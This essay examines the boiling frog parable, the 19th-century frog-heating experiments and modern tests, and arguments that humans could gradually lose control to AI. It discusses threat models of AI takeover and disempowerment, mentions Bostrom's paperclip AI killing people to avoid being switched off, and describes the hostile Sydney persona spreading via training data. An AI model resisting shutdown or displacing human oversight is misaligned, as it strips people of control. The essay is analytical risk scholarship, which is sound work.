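# The boiling frog parable and gradual AI disempowerment

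## The parable and the argument it makes

In the boiling frog parable, a frog that lands in hot water jumps out, but a frog in slowly heated water never notices the change and stays until it dies. Biologists dispute whether real frogs behave this way. People tell the story as a warning about their own societies, and some writers on artificial intelligence (AI) now use it to describe the possibility that humanity loses control of its affairs through many small steps. The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh, for instance, writes of a "boiling frog scenario" in which AI harms slowly converge until some trigger brings society down. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such accounts, contrasts them with the older picture in which AI systems rapidly seize power.

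Gradual disempowerment is the loss of human influence over the economy, culture and the state as AI replaces people in them step by step. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that these systems have served people largely because they depended on human work and cooperation, and that this dependence could fade without any sudden jump in what AI can do.

### Who tells the story

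People have used the parable to support very different causes. In June 1960 Walter Trohan of the Chicago Tribune used it against Americans who wanted to thaw the Cold War whatever the consequences; the warming water stood for détente. In 1980 a survivalist in the Washington Post used it to predict the collapse of civilisation, saying that things were getting worse so steadily that nobody would have time to jump out. Crispin Tickell, a British diplomat, told it in a 1990 lecture on climate change. Al Gore told it in a 1989 newspaper article and in the 2006 film *An Inconvenient Truth*, where someone rescues the frog. Libertarians apply it to civil liberties, as the law professor Eugene Volokh notes in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Small Change Tolerance Slippery Slopes (Reposted)*, a blog extract from his 2003 article on slippery slopes. They argue that people resist the outright removal of a right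 but tolerate its slow erosion. The journalist James Fallows, quoted in the blog post *Climate change and boiling frogs*, calls the frog a staple of political and business speeches.

The parable isn't tied to any political position, and it doesn't help identify which trends are dangerous, because harmless changes can be gradual too. Trohan needed separate evidence that détente would do harm, as Gore did for carbon emissions.

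Some people have also recommended gradual change as a way to avoid resistance. Managers cite the frog to argue that staff will accept change if it comes slowly. Volokh reproduces a television exchange in which Barbara Fass, the mayor of Stockton, California, defends a ban on assault rifles and says that gun control has to come "one step at a time". The same idea appears in a passage of Plato's *Phaedrus* included in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Slippery Slope Arguments in History*, where Socrates remarks that a speaker who shifts from one thing to its opposite is more likely to escape detection by taking small steps. In these versions, someone controls the change and wants others not to react. Accounts of gradual disempowerment mostly involve no such person. Kulveit and colleagues hold that the process needs no deliberate scheme by AI systems, only companies, states and individuals who follow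 their own incentives.

### Five assumptions

As an argument, the parable needs five things to be true together, and any of them can fail while the others hold.

1. Harm accumulates. If the changes cancel out, level off or turn out to be harmless, then staying put is the right decision. Water that warms to 25 °C and stops there is a bath.

2. Each step is too small to cause alarm. Where people do react to small steps, gradualness can even protect them, because they get many chances to object. Volokh gives the case of voters who oppose any tax increase at all: supporters of higher taxes might find it easier to win one big fight over a rise from 20% to 40% than ten fights over two points each.

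3. No absolute level causes alarm either. Small steps alone would not kill the frog. A frog that always left at 35 °C would get out however slowly the water reached that temperature, provided it could still move. Volokh describes the frog's trouble as a sensory failure, in that it registers changes in temperature and not temperature itself. A legal limit on lead in drinking water repairs just this failure in people, since the limit applies however slowly the lead arrived.

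4. Escape is possible early and impossible late. If the frog could never have escaped, an earlier alarm would have gained it nothing. If it can escape at any time, it may as well wait until the water hurts. Much of the weight in the AI versions rests here: Kulveit and colleagues speak of an "effectively irreversible" loss of influence.

5. The frog would notice the same harm if it came suddenly. If it would not, then speed is beside the point. Carbon monoxide has no smell whether it fills a room in a minute or overnight, and what the sleeper needs is a detector.

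Let *x* be the temperature of the water and *L* the temperature above which the frog can no longer get out. Let *d* be the smallest sudden rise that startles the frog, and *T* the temperature that makes it jump out no matter how the water reached it. The frog dies if *x* climbs past *L*, every rise stays below *d*, and *T* either does not exist or is above *L*. In the other half of the story, the frog is dropped into hot water and jumps out, which requires only that the sudden rise exceed *d* and leave the frog able to jump.

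Put this way, the parable depends heavily on the order of *T* and *L*. A frog that is very bad at sensing small changes is still safe if its *T* is low enough. Anyone who fears slow change can therefore defend against it in two ways, by getting better at noticing each small step or by setting a fixed limit well short of the point of no return. The usual moral of the story ("pay more attention") covers only the first.

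### Three ways to stay in the pot

The frog in the story stays in the pot because it does not notice the water getting hotter. Many people who invoke the story are worried instead about a public that notices the change but does not care, or that cares but cannot act. Using the same story for all three problems obscures the fact that they need different remedies.

*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) warns that human control over military systems could shrink so subtly that nobody notices until it is already gone. The paper proposes long-run studies and forecasting methods that might detect the trend before the worst losses of control.

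Measuring a change does little when people already know about it and don't mind. Volokh thinks most voters would say they don't much care about a ban on .50-calibre rifles, which are rare and owned by almost nobody they know. He calls this "small change apathy" and considers it sensible, since people have limited time for politics and spend it on the big questions. Reporters also lose interest by the sixth or seventh step of a long sequence. Voters may defer to politicians or the press on a minor proposal, though they would not defer on a ban covering guns owned by a fifth of the population. This apathy favours the side whose supporters are more committed, because they turn up for small votes when others don't.

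A thought experiment by the philosopher Warren Quinn extends the point to a person who knows everything relevant and cares a good deal about the outcome. Asgeirsson describes it in *The Influence of the Sorites Paradox in Practical Philosophy*. Someone wears a device that delivers electric shocks at settings from 0 to 1,000, and cannot feel the difference between any setting and the next. The person receives $10,000 each time they turn the dial up one setting. Each offer looks worth taking, but at 1,000 the person would gladly give back all $10 million to return to 0.

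Quinn concluded that a rational agent should choose a stopping point in advance and keep to it, even when the next offer looks as good as the last. Sergio Tenenbaum and Diana Raffman reply that no best stopping point exists, because "a relatively pain-free life" is a vague goal. The agent may stop anywhere within a fuzzy range, but must stop. On both views, the agent has to put a judgment about the whole series above the judgment about each step, and detecting pain more accurately would not provide that judgment.

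Other people notice the danger and care about it, but stay in the water because getting out alone would ruin them. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) describes companies that replace human managers with AI decision-makers even though nobody wants to surrender authority, because a firm that refuses falls behind at once. Kulveit and colleagues ask whether humans would notice and coordinate to stop this, and answer "Not necessarily". Their main reason is that companies that profit from replacing workers would use their growing wealth to influence the same governments and public attitudes that might have restrained them.

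The parable leaves out competition because it contains only one frog, which loses nothing to a rival by jumping. In a competitive version, all the frogs could know the water was heating and still lack an agreement to leave together or some change in what they would lose by leaving. If this is the real danger from AI, as much of the argument for gradual disempowerment implies, the parable illustrates it rather poorly.

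### The heap, the slope and the moving baseline

The sorites paradox is a much older version of the frog's predicament. It takes its name from the Greek word for "heap" and probably goes back to Eubulides in the fourth century BC. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sorites Paradox* (1997) gives the standard form. One grain of wheat does not make a heap. If one grain doesn't, two don't; if two don't, three don't; and by the same reasoning a million grains don't. The argument also runs backwards, from a million grains that do make a heap to a single grain that does. Both versions rely on what philosophers call tolerance, the idea that a tiny difference can never change whether a word like "heap" or "bald" applies.

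Laurence Goldstein connected the frog parable to the sorites paradox in a 2000 article titled "How to boil a live frog". In the frog's version of the paradox, water at 20 °C is safe, warming safe water by a tenth of a degree never makes it unsafe, and so boiling water is safe. But the paradox is a puzzle about reasoning with vague words, and it would trouble even someone who had counted every grain in the heap. The frog has to leave before the water reaches a temperature that a physiologist could measure, and it can do that without a theory of the word "hot".

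Vagueness does matter in one part of the parable, the setting of *T*. No single delegated decision turns a society that governs itself into one that does not, so any fixed limit will look arbitrary to people who want to go one step past it. We should therefore expect pressure on the limit, but that is hardly a reason to do without one. Courts have long faced the same problem. Asgeirsson recounts the legal philosopher Timothy Endicott's example of a rule that the state must prosecute defendants "within a reasonable time". One more day never seems to make a delay unreasonable, but courts must still let one case go ahead and throw out another that is almost the same.

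A slippery slope differs from both. In the opening instalment of The Volokh Conspiracy's *Slippery Slope June*, Volokh defines it as a situation in which decision A, which one might find attractive, makes it materially more likely that other people will bring about decision B, which one opposes. His main example is gun registration leading to confiscation. Registration might change attitudes to gun ownership or give campaigners momentum, but the routes he finds fairly plausible are more mechanical. Police can use a register to identify which houses to search, and it may also give them legal grounds for the searches. A later instalment stresses that many such routes have little to do with people growing used to things.

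In the frog's pot, water at 30 °C does not make water at 31 °C any more likely, because the burner causes every rise in temperature. Volokh accordingly treats the frog's inattention as one of several mechanisms that can make a slope slippery. Gradual disempowerment looks more like his gun register. *Superintelligence Strategy* describes firms whose AI systems set a pace that only more AI can match, so each step helps to cause the next. An argument of that form needs evidence about causes. Asgeirsson argues that, in general, small steps prove nothing by themselves, and that respectable slippery-slope arguments get their force from empirical claims about likely consequences.

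A shifting baseline is a standard of comparison that moves with recent experience, so that slow change looks small. The fisheries scientist Daniel Pauly used the idea to explain why people underrate long environmental decline. Each generation takes the fish stocks of its own early years as normal and measures losses from there. This may explain the parable's assumption that no absolute level causes alarm. Baselines can shift even when everybody is watching carefully, because the people who remember the cooler water retire and their successors take warmer water as normal.

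### What "slow" means in slow takeoff

In a slow takeoff, AI becomes very powerful through a continuous series of stages, each somewhat more capable than the last. This may still take only a few years.

The term "slow takeoff" misleads people, as the LessWrong writer Raemon argues in *"Slow" takeoff is a terrible term for "maybe even faster takeoff, actually"*. "Slow" here means smooth, without a sudden leap, and Raemon prefers "smooth" and "sharp" to "slow" and "fast". A smooth takeoff could well finish sooner in calendar time, because AI systems that are useful early can help build their successors. Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds* makes a related point with graphs of the two paths. The "slow" curve is higher than the "fast" one at every point, since the "fast" world has weak AI right up to the leap.

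Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* reports a test offered by Paul Christiano, an AI researcher and the best-known defender of the gradual view. He expects world output to double over some complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Even this slow case means growth of about 19% a year over those four years, compared with roughly 3% in the world economy today.

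In the frog story, the water warms both smoothly and slowly, two properties that this vocabulary separates. Smooth growth at 19% a year would arguably not be slow. A year's change at that pace might be large enough to alarm people, but they would then have much less time to get out.

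## What frogs do in slowly heated water

The word "slow" causes the same difficulty in the frog experiments. Experimenters have heated frogs at rates from about 0.12 °C to 3.8 °C per minute, a thirtyfold range, and have reported opposite results. Most, but not all, of the contradictions disappear when the heating rates are compared.

### Goltz and the frog without a brain

In 1869, the German physiologist Friedrich Goltz heated frogs in water while looking for the seat of the soul. He compared intact frogs with frogs whose brains he had removed, and raised the water from 17.5 °C to 56 °C in about ten minutes. The intact frogs tried to escape when the water reached 25 °C, while the brainless frogs sat still until they died.

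Goltz thought the frogs behaved differently because the one without a brain no longer felt the heat as something to get away from. Sulphuric acid applied suddenly could still make it move, so it wasn't simply paralysed. At this heating rate, the parable is true only of frogs without a brain.

### Heinzmann's slower flame

In 1872 Heinzmann, a medical student at Jena, slowed the heating to about a twentieth of Goltz's rate. It was already known that heat can destroy a motor nerve, the kind that makes muscles contract, without causing a twitch if the temperature rises slowly enough. In *Ueber die Wirkung sehr allmäliger Aenderungen thermischer Reize auf die Empfindungsnerven*, he asked whether sensory nerves behave the same way, so that a frog could die of heat without trying to defend itself.

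Heinzmann began with frogs whose cerebral hemispheres he had destroyed. Some hung from a hook through the jaw with one leg in the water, and others sat on a cork in a glass cylinder. A gas flame the size of a lentil heated the water. In the first trial, the water around the leg warmed from 23 °C to 34 °C in 55 minutes, and the frog did nothing but breathe. Then the temperature accidentally jumped by a degree, and the frog moved. When he repeated the trial without this mistake, the water reached 38.6 °C in 80 minutes and the leg became completely rigid. When he dipped the frog's other leg into the same water, the frog reacted at once.

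Intact frogs gave him far more trouble. A slammed door or a falling object could make them jump, and he admits that a great many trials failed. He hung two by the jaw with rubber caps over their heads. One grew restless, which ended the trial early, and the other grabbed at the hook and tried to pull off its cap. He suspected that the pierced jaw was to blame, so he hung the next frog under its forelegs, and it stayed quiet until rigor set in at 38 °C. But a hanging frog might keep still out of exhaustion, so he didn't consider this conclusive either.

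In Heinzmann's final arrangement, the frog sat on moss in a glass basin and was free to leave. It was behind a cardboard screen with holes for watching the animal and the thermometer. The water warmed from about 23 °C to 39 °C in 95 minutes in one trial and from 21 °C to 37.8 °C in 86 minutes in another, and neither frog moved. At 38.5 °C, a third frog moved only the front of its body, which was above the water; the submerged part was already rigid. Heinzmann mentions several more successful trials without describing them.

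All these trials ended in what he called *Wärmestarre*, or heat rigor, a stiffening that he said was always fatal. He distinguished it from the milder state of a frog that had spent five minutes in water at 37 °C. Such a frog ignored pinching, a flame, acetic acid and electric shocks, but reacted normally again within 20 to 25 minutes.

These trials show that an intact frog can sit through slow heating until it dies, but not how often it will. Heinzmann treated a trial as spoiled if the frog moved, usually blamed the movement on a disturbance or the frog's own restlessness, and never reported how many trials failed. His failures could easily include frogs that left because it was too hot. He did find that every trial failed when the heating went above about 0.3 °C per minute.

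Heinzmann also froze frogs slowly, with much the same result. One sat quietly as the temperature fell to −4 °C, then suddenly tried to flee, but its hind legs had already frozen solid. He never found out what had disturbed it.

### Fratscher's flame and Sedgwick's answer

In 1875, Carl Fratscher heated frogs even more slowly. He kept unharmed frogs two-thirds under water and warmed one from 20 °C to 38 °C in 2 hours and 16 minutes (experiment 36) and another from 20.3 °C to 36.5 °C in 2 hours and 19 minutes (experiment 37). Both stayed where they were and eventually stopped breathing.

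His experiment 38 is more informative because he changed the heating rate for a single frog. The water warmed from 21 °C to 25 °C over 31 minutes, about as slowly as before. Fratscher then enlarged the flame, and the temperature rose from 26 °C to 29 °C in five minutes. The frog became very agitated and tried to get out, about 8 °C below the temperature at which the other two had died.

The American biologist William Thompson Sedgwick reviewed this literature in the 1880s and proposed that the experimenters had disagreed because they had heated their frogs at different rates. He concluded that even a normal frog makes no reflex movement if the heating is gradual enough, but that it will not stay at rest if the heating is somewhat faster, even at a rate people would fairly call gradual. Some later quotations of Sedgwick say that this faster heating will not secure the frog's "response". His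 argument requires "repose", so the misquotation reverses his conclusion.

Sedgwick's account fits the intact frogs well. Goltz's frog struggled at 3.8 °C per minute, Fratscher's at 0.6 °C per minute, and Heinzmann's at anything over 0.3 °C per minute. The account fits the operated frogs less well. One of Heinzmann's frogs without hemispheres tried to escape at 32 °C when he heated it at about 0.4 °C per minute, whereas Goltz's brainless frog sat through heating almost ten times as fast. Perhaps this is because Heinzmann destroyed only part of the brain.

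### Why the frogs sat still

Knowing the heating rates at which frogs stay put doesn't explain why they stay. Goltz's explanation, that frogs lose feeling when they lose their brains, can't apply to frogs whose brains were intact.

The English physiologist Michael Foster confirmed Goltz's contrast between whole and brainless frogs but explained it differently. In *Effects of Temperature on Reflex Action*, an 1873 letter to *Nature*, he answered a critic who thought that the heated frog had lost its sensitivity to temperature. Foster pointed out that a frog with only its toes in gradually heated water pulls its leg away. When the whole body warms up, the frog's reactions to chemicals weaken as well as its reactions to heat. In his view, slow heating is a very slight stimulus, and by the time the water is hot, the heat has dulled the frog's reflexes too much for a slight stimulus to trigger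 them, though acid, a much stronger stimulus, still can.

Heinzmann thought the frogs stayed still because the heating was slow. He argued that a nerve fires only if the change inside it happens fast enough, and he used his trials to extend this law from motor nerves to sensory ones. He added that above a certain temperature the frog seemed to fall into a kind of sleep, like an animal freezing to death, and that he could then heat it somewhat faster.

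The trials with one leg in the water favour Heinzmann's account. Most of the frog's body was outside the bath, and the other leg reacted strongly when dipped, so a general dulling of reflexes can hardly explain why the heated leg hung still. Foster's frogs did withdraw their toes, but he may have heated the water faster. Both causes could affect frogs sitting in the bath. Slow heating would keep the frog still at 30 °C, and near 37 °C the frog would lose most of its ability to react.

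Heinzmann also tried slow heating on himself. He put two fingers into a glass of mercury while his professor, W. Preyer, warmed or cooled it behind a screen. The mercury rose from 35.8 °C to 37.1 °C in seven minutes without his noticing, but he felt the next rise, a sudden one to 38.3 °C. In another trial the temperature fell by 4 °C over 15 minutes, and the person being tested didn't notice that either. Some other volunteers thought the mercury was cooling when it was warming. These trials are better evidence about people than the frog experiments are, though they covered changes of only a few degrees and none continued until it hurt.

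### The modern debunkings

The nineteenth-century frogs died at temperatures between 36 °C and 45 °C, far below boiling point. The psychologist Edward Wheeler Scripture used the wrong word in 1897 when he wrote in *The New Psychology* that a live frog "can actually be boiled without a movement" if the heating is slow enough. The rate he gave, 0.002 °C per second for two and a half hours, would raise the temperature by only 18 °C. A 2010 article on the Australian website ABC Science took "boiled" literally, calculated that the water must have started at 82 °C, and treated that absurd starting temperature as a reason to doubt the experiment.

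Biologists have disputed the story. In 1995 the Harvard biologist Douglas Melton told *Fast Company* that a frog put into boiling water dies rather than jumping out, and that frogs in cold water "don't sit still for you" while it heats. George Zug, a curator of reptiles and amphibians at the National Museum of Natural History in Washington, agreed that a frog would leave if it could. We would expect this because frogs can't regulate their body heat from within as mammals do. They control it largely by moving to warmer or cooler places, and a frog that didn't would not survive long in the wild.

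Victor Hutchison, a retired zoologist at the University of Oklahoma, called the legend "entirely incorrect" in 2002. He pointed to routine experiments in which zoologists heat frogs to find their critical thermal maximum, the body temperature at which an animal loses coordinated movement and can no longer escape. They warm the water by about 1 °C per minute. The frog becomes more active as the temperature rises, and jumps out if it can.

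But 1 °C per minute is more than three times the fastest rate at which Heinzmann had any success, and about eight times Fratscher's. The old experimenters would have predicted that Hutchison's frogs would struggle. His evidence refutes the popular version of the story, with a pot on a stove, but not the results of the slowest trials.

### Bullfrogs in a warm tin

A Brazilian experiment with young American bullfrogs came closer to those rates. In *Effects of dehydration on thermoregulatory behavior and thermal tolerance limits*, Guevara-Molina, Gomes and Camacho (2020) measured the voluntary thermal maximum, the body temperature at which an animal chooses to leave a warming place. They put each frog in a dry metal container with a light, half-open lid it could easily push aside, and warmed the container at 0.17 °C to 0.87 °C per minute. All 15 fully hydrated frogs left, at an average body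 temperature of 35.9 °C. The heating rate had no detectable effect on the temperature at which they left, and the paper contrasts this result with the popular belief about slow heating.

The slowest of these rates matches Heinzmann's, so the two results conflict to some extent. But no trial lasted longer than 68 minutes, and a hydrated frog that starts at 20 °C has to warm by at least 0.23 °C per minute to reach 35.9 °C in that time. Few of the hydrated frogs can therefore have warmed as slowly as Heinzmann's did, and none as slowly as Fratscher's. These trials also used juvenile bullfrogs in a dry tin, whereas Heinzmann and Fratscher used a different kind of frog, sitting in water.

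The frogs left shortly before the heat would have disabled them. Guevara-Molina and colleagues heated another 15 hydrated frogs and kept turning them onto their backs until they could no longer right themselves. This happened at 36.8 °C on average, less than one degree above the temperature at which the first group had walked out. At the typical heating rate, a frog would warm by that much in about three minutes. Heinzmann had similarly noticed that a frog at 22 °C pulled its leg out of suddenly hot water only if the water was at least 36 °C to 38 °C, about the temperature at which slow heating made the animals rigid.

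Slower heating might close the gap between the voluntary maximum, at which a frog chooses to leave, and the critical thermal maximum, at which it loses control of its legs. In the bullfrogs, the critical maximum fell by nearly half a degree for every 0.1 °C per minute reduction in the heating rate, according to the fitted model, while the voluntary maximum did not change. If that trend continued down to Fratscher's rates, the frogs would lose control of their legs at about 35.5 °C, slightly below their voluntary maximum. This is only a guess, because the calculation extends well beyond the measured rates and the two maxima come from different frogs. But if it is right, a frog could die in slowly heated water even if it sensed absolute temperature accurately.

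Water loss affected whether frogs escaped much more than heating rate did. The experimenters dried 15 frogs in front of a fan until they weighed 80% of their hydrated weight. Seven left the container, at an average of 31.3 °C. The other eight stayed and died, although frogs this dehydrated can still move. The paper suggests that they may have stopped sensing the danger, but also that staying put can be the better choice for a dehydrated frog sheltering under a stone in a dry pond.

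The table lists the main results for intact frogs, from the fastest heating to the slowest. The bullfrogs in it are the hydrated ones.

| Experiment | Temperature | Heating rate (°C per minute) | What the frog did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goltz, 1869 | 17.5 to 56 °C | 3.8 | Tried to escape at 25 °C |
| Trials described by Hutchison, 2002 | Not given | About 1 | Grew active, jumped out if it could |
| Fratscher, experiment 38, larger flame | 26 to 29 °C | 0.6 | Tried to escape |
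| Guevara-Molina and colleagues, 2020 | About 20 to 35.9 °C | 0.17 to 0.87 | All 15 left |
| Heinzmann, 1872, two trials | 21 to 37.8 °C; 23 to 39 °C | 0.20; 0.17 | Stayed and died |
| Fratscher, experiments 36 and 37, 1875 | 20 to 38 °C; 20.3 to 36.5 °C | 0.13; 0.12 | Stayed and died |

Other animals don't follow the frogs' pattern. *Electrophysiological Investigation of Different Methods of Anesthesia in Lobster and Crayfish* describes an experiment, prompted by the frog legend, in which three lobsters and seven crayfish were warmed from 7 °C to 40 °C at about 1 °C per minute. All of them died without visible movement or stress, though frogs heated at that rate get out. Gardener ants left a heated chamber at lower temperatures when the heating was slower, the opposite of what the parable predicts. One kind of lizard did the same, while lizards that actively regulate their temperature left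 at the same temperature whatever the heating rate.

### What is left of the story

Both halves of the popular story are false. Boiling water kills a frog before it can jump out, and a frog in a pot heated at any ordinary speed tries to escape. The claim that a frog would jump out is more plausible if the water is hot but not boiling, since Heinzmann's frogs still reacted when he dipped their legs into water at 70 °C, the hottest he tried.

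Whether frogs sit still in very slowly heated water remains unsettled. The evidence that they do is a handful of trials from the 1870s, selected by experimenters who hoped the frogs would not move. Fratscher published in Jena's own scientific journal, so his work may not be an independent check on Heinzmann's. But both men described their methods and reported their failures, and no modern experimenter appears to have repeated the trials at heating rates of 0.1 °C to 0.2 °C per minute. Until someone does, it is reasonable to think that some frogs sit still under these conditions, but not to be sure that most would.

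How much the behavior of real frogs matters to the parable depends on what people use it for. James Fallows campaigned against the story in *The Atlantic* from 2006, calling it a "stupid canard" and asking writers to stop repeating it. In July 2009 the economist Paul Krugman used the frog in a *New York Times* column but noted that real frogs behave differently. Fallows then declared "peace on the boiled frog front", saying writers could keep using the story if they admitted that it wasn't literally true.

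Eugene Volokh took a more relaxed view in 2003, arguing that the frog is a useful metaphor whatever real frogs do, just as people talk about an ostrich with its head in the sand without caring how ostriches behave. That seems right as long as the speaker has other support for the point the frog illustrates. The story does more harm when it is presented as biological evidence that living things can't detect slow change. Most of the frogs in these experiments did detect it, and Heinzmann's test of two fingers in warm mercury is hardly enough to show that people don't.

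## How people could lose control to AI step by step

In the frog experiments, the danger was the temperature of the water. Writers who fear a slow loss of control to AI disagree about what the corresponding danger is. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, points to the way many small harms from AI leave society less and less able to absorb a shock. Kulveit and colleagues worry instead that institutions will stop needing people.

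### Small harms, then a trigger

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Most writing about AI has assumed that such a catastrophe would be sudden. In a thought experiment by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, a superintelligent AI has the single goal of making paperclips, so it kills people before they can switch it off and uses their bodies as raw material. Kasirzadeh calls existential risk from one abrupt, large event "decisive risk". The philosopher Toby Ord makes suddenness part of the definition, writing that a true existential catastrophe "must by its very nature be the decisive moment of ...".

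Kasirzadeh's alternative is accumulative risk, existential risk that builds up through smaller harms until a trigger causes collapse. People usually discuss these harms, such as disinformation, surveillance and lost jobs, as AI ethics issues. Researchers who worry about extinction tend to treat them as a separate and lesser subject. Kasirzadeh thinks this separation is a mistake, because enough lesser harms together could produce the catastrophe those researchers fear.

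Kasirzadeh's account borrows from systems analysis, the study of how the parts of a complex system affect one another. It begins with small disruptions, perhaps a software bug or a run of convincing fake videos. These spread because the economy, politics and the military depend on each other. They can also reinforce themselves. For example, a government uses AI to watch its citizens, the citizens resist, the government watches them more closely, and democratic institutions weaken. Each round leaves society less able to correct the next problem. Kasirzadeh allows for partial recoveries and draws the path as a zigzag, but society grows more fragile overall. Eventually it collapses after a shock that a healthier society would have survived.

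She illustrates this with a scenario set in 2040, the "perfect storm MISTER". The letters stand for manipulation, insecurity, surveillance and erosion of trust, economic destabilisation, and rights infringement. In this scenario, automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and the richest 0.1% control more than 70% of the world's wealth. Fake material has made rational public debate almost impossible. Hackers break into household devices, including mirrors and refrigerators, and networks of hijacked machines can attack power grids.

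An AI-driven cyberattack on power grids across three continents triggers the collapse. The blackouts crash financial markets that AI had already made unstable, and people riot. After years of disinformation, people no longer trust each other enough to restore order. Governments are too busy with their own crises to coordinate, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

The step from collapse to permanent collapse has the least support. Kasirzadeh considers the objection that earlier civilisations fell without permanently ruining humanity's prospects. She answers that today's world is far more interconnected, and gives COVID-19 as an example. The pandemic is good evidence that a crisis can spread quickly around the world. But societies came through it, so it is weak evidence that a global breakdown would be permanent.

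### Institutions that stop needing people

Kulveit and colleagues describe how people could lose control without a triggering event. They start by asking why economies, cultures and states serve people as well as they do. Part of the answer is that people steer these systems on purpose, when they vote, strike or boycott a company. But people also have influence because the systems can't run without them. This second kind of influence is easy to overlook because every society has had it.

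In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70% of GDP, and workers have received about 60% of GDP for over a century. Customers have money to spend mainly because somebody needs their work. Earlier machines took over particular tasks, such as weaving or arithmetic, and workers moved on to others. If AI can do almost any mental work more cheaply, there may be no other work for them to move to. Workers would then no longer receive most of the money, and companies would have less reason to make what ordinary people want. The change could also begin early, because students and employers won't invest in skills they expect AI to replace.

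People could lose influence while growing richer. They could live well on investments or state payments while AI systems make more and more of the economic decisions, which Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment. Under absolute disempowerment, AI-run businesses outbid people for land, energy and raw materials until even necessities become hard to afford.

A similar argument applies to culture. Ideas have always needed people to hold and spread them, so an ideology that ruins the communities that believe in it tends to disappear along with them. That limit weakens once AI systems can create and spread ideas themselves. Kulveit and colleagues see a small early example in "Sydney", a moody and sometimes hostile personality that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, journalists wrote about it, and the text ended up in the training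 data of later models. A few lines of prompting can now bring out similar behaviour in models from other companies. Sydney did little harm, but it spread partly because AI models could easily reproduce it.

States need people as taxpayers, officials and soldiers. Governments funded by oil depend less on their citizens' taxes and tend to be less accountable to them, and the same might be true of a government funded by taxes on AI companies. Soldiers and police officers can refuse an order to attack a crowd, which restrains even dictators, but automated forces would remove that restraint.

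The oil comparison only partly supports the argument. Norway has a lot of oil and is still a democracy, but it was one long before it found the oil. If that order matters, strong institutions might survive the loss of their economic foundations, at least for a while.

Obvious remedies might fail because solving an economic or cultural problem can create a political one. If a government taxes AI companies and pays every citizen an income, households can pay their bills, but they now depend on a state that no longer depends on them. If the government regulates AI content to protect people from manipulation, it gains power over what citizens can say and read. Giving voters more direct control over the state doesn't necessarily solve this, because AI may be shaping what they want. Kulveit and colleagues concede that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process.

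*Superintelligence Strategy* argues that a gradual loss of control would be hard to reverse. As AI systems move from emails and paperwork to whole departments and supply chains, the people who used to run these lose the skills to take them back. Switching the systems off would eventually be like shutting down the power grid. Paul Christiano described the general idea earlier, in his 2019 essay "What failure looks like", which warned that machine learning could cause a "slow-rolling catastrophe" by making society better at getting what it can measure.

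*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. On this definition, people can lose control without AI gaining any, as in Kasirzadeh's blackout, when nobody is in charge. People can also lose control at one level and keep it at another. A voter in the world that Kulveit and colleagues describe might still choose her job, her home and her president, yet have no real say over what the economy is for.

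### Where the frog fits

The boiling frog, which Kasirzadeh chose to illustrate accumulative risk, is a fairly poor comparison. The frog dies because the water becomes too hot, whereas the society she describes collapses from a shock it could once have survived. Someone who recorded only the size of each new harm could miss the danger, because society has become less able to withstand harm. She also mentions a glass under increasing pressure, which is a better comparison because it holds until it shatters.

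Her scenario also isn't very gradual by the end. People would almost certainly notice the loss of 40% of all jobs. The parable fits 2040 much less well than the early years, when each hacked appliance looks like an isolated incident.

Gradual disempowerment has no sudden break, so it is closer to the slowly heated pot. But competition may keep people from stopping it even when they see exactly what is happening. People can also fail to notice the danger. In a simplified model that Kulveit and colleagues adapt from work by economists, wages rise during the first part of automation and collapse before it is complete. Someone who judged the change by her pay would at first think it was going well. For this reason, Kulveit and colleagues also want to track other quantities, such as AI's share of GDP and the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI systems make.

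Unlike the frog, people also control the heat. They build AI systems, buy them and write the laws about them, so they can slow the loss of control without giving up AI. But many countries develop AI, and one that slows down alone may fall behind the others and still gradually lose control.

Turning the burner down takes time, whereas a frog can jump at once. Suppose people raise the alarm when the water reaches a temperature *T*, and can no longer save themselves above *L*. If the water warms by *r* degrees per minute and they need *t* minutes to respond, it will be *rt* degrees hotter by the time they act. They are safe only if

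*T* + *rt* < *L*.

If an alarm sounds at 35 °C and the limit is 40 °C, people have ten minutes to respond when the water warms by half a degree per minute, but only five when it warms by a full degree per minute. In the frog experiments, the slowest heating was the deadliest because it triggered no alarm, but fast change can be deadlier for people who need a long time to act, even when everyone sees it coming.

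AI may well be moving faster than regulators can adapt, as Kulveit and colleagues warn. According to *Superintelligence Strategy*, by 2025 investment in AI training had doubled every year for nearly a decade. At that pace, investment would quadruple in the two years it might take to pass and enforce a law. But spending doesn't measure how much authority people have handed over to AI, and a ministry may take years to start using capabilities that AI models already have.

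### Would people sit still?

In August 2026 the Czech researcher Petr Jedlička objected that both accounts show a society sliding towards catastrophe while hardly anyone fights back. In *Why do we need social singularity?* he argues that they include only reinforcing feedback, in which each change speeds up the next. Real societies, he says, also contain feedback that counteracts change, because people reflect on what is happening to them, organise and resist.

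Jedlička's examples of workers resisting new technology include the Luddites, English textile workers who smashed power looms in 1811 and 1812, and the Swing Riots of the 1830s, in which rioters destroyed threshing machines. More recently, Hollywood writers went on strike and demanded rules on the use of AI. Jedlička adds that many of the workers AI now threatens are skilled professionals, who may be better able to organise than the Luddites were. He also doubts that disempowerment would be global. The European Union protects workers more than the United States does, and the Chinese Communist Party tightly controls China's economy, so AI may spread at different speeds and with different results.

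Jedlička argues that expectations can change outcomes. Customers who think a bank is about to fail will withdraw their money and make it fail, even if it was sound. Predictions about AI could have the opposite effect. If enough people expect to lose control, they may act in time to keep it. He uses the term "social singularity" for the moment when such expectations become powerful enough to redirect the development of AI. A persuasive paper on gradual disempowerment might therefore help people avoid the outcome it predicts.

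Both accounts include forces that could counter the loss of human control, as well as feedback that reinforces it. Kasirzadeh describes a zigzag path with partial recoveries, and citizens who resist surveillance. Kulveit and colleagues discuss protest, regulation and redistribution at length, and explain how each could fail. Neither paper works out how strong the resistance would be or under what conditions it would succeed.

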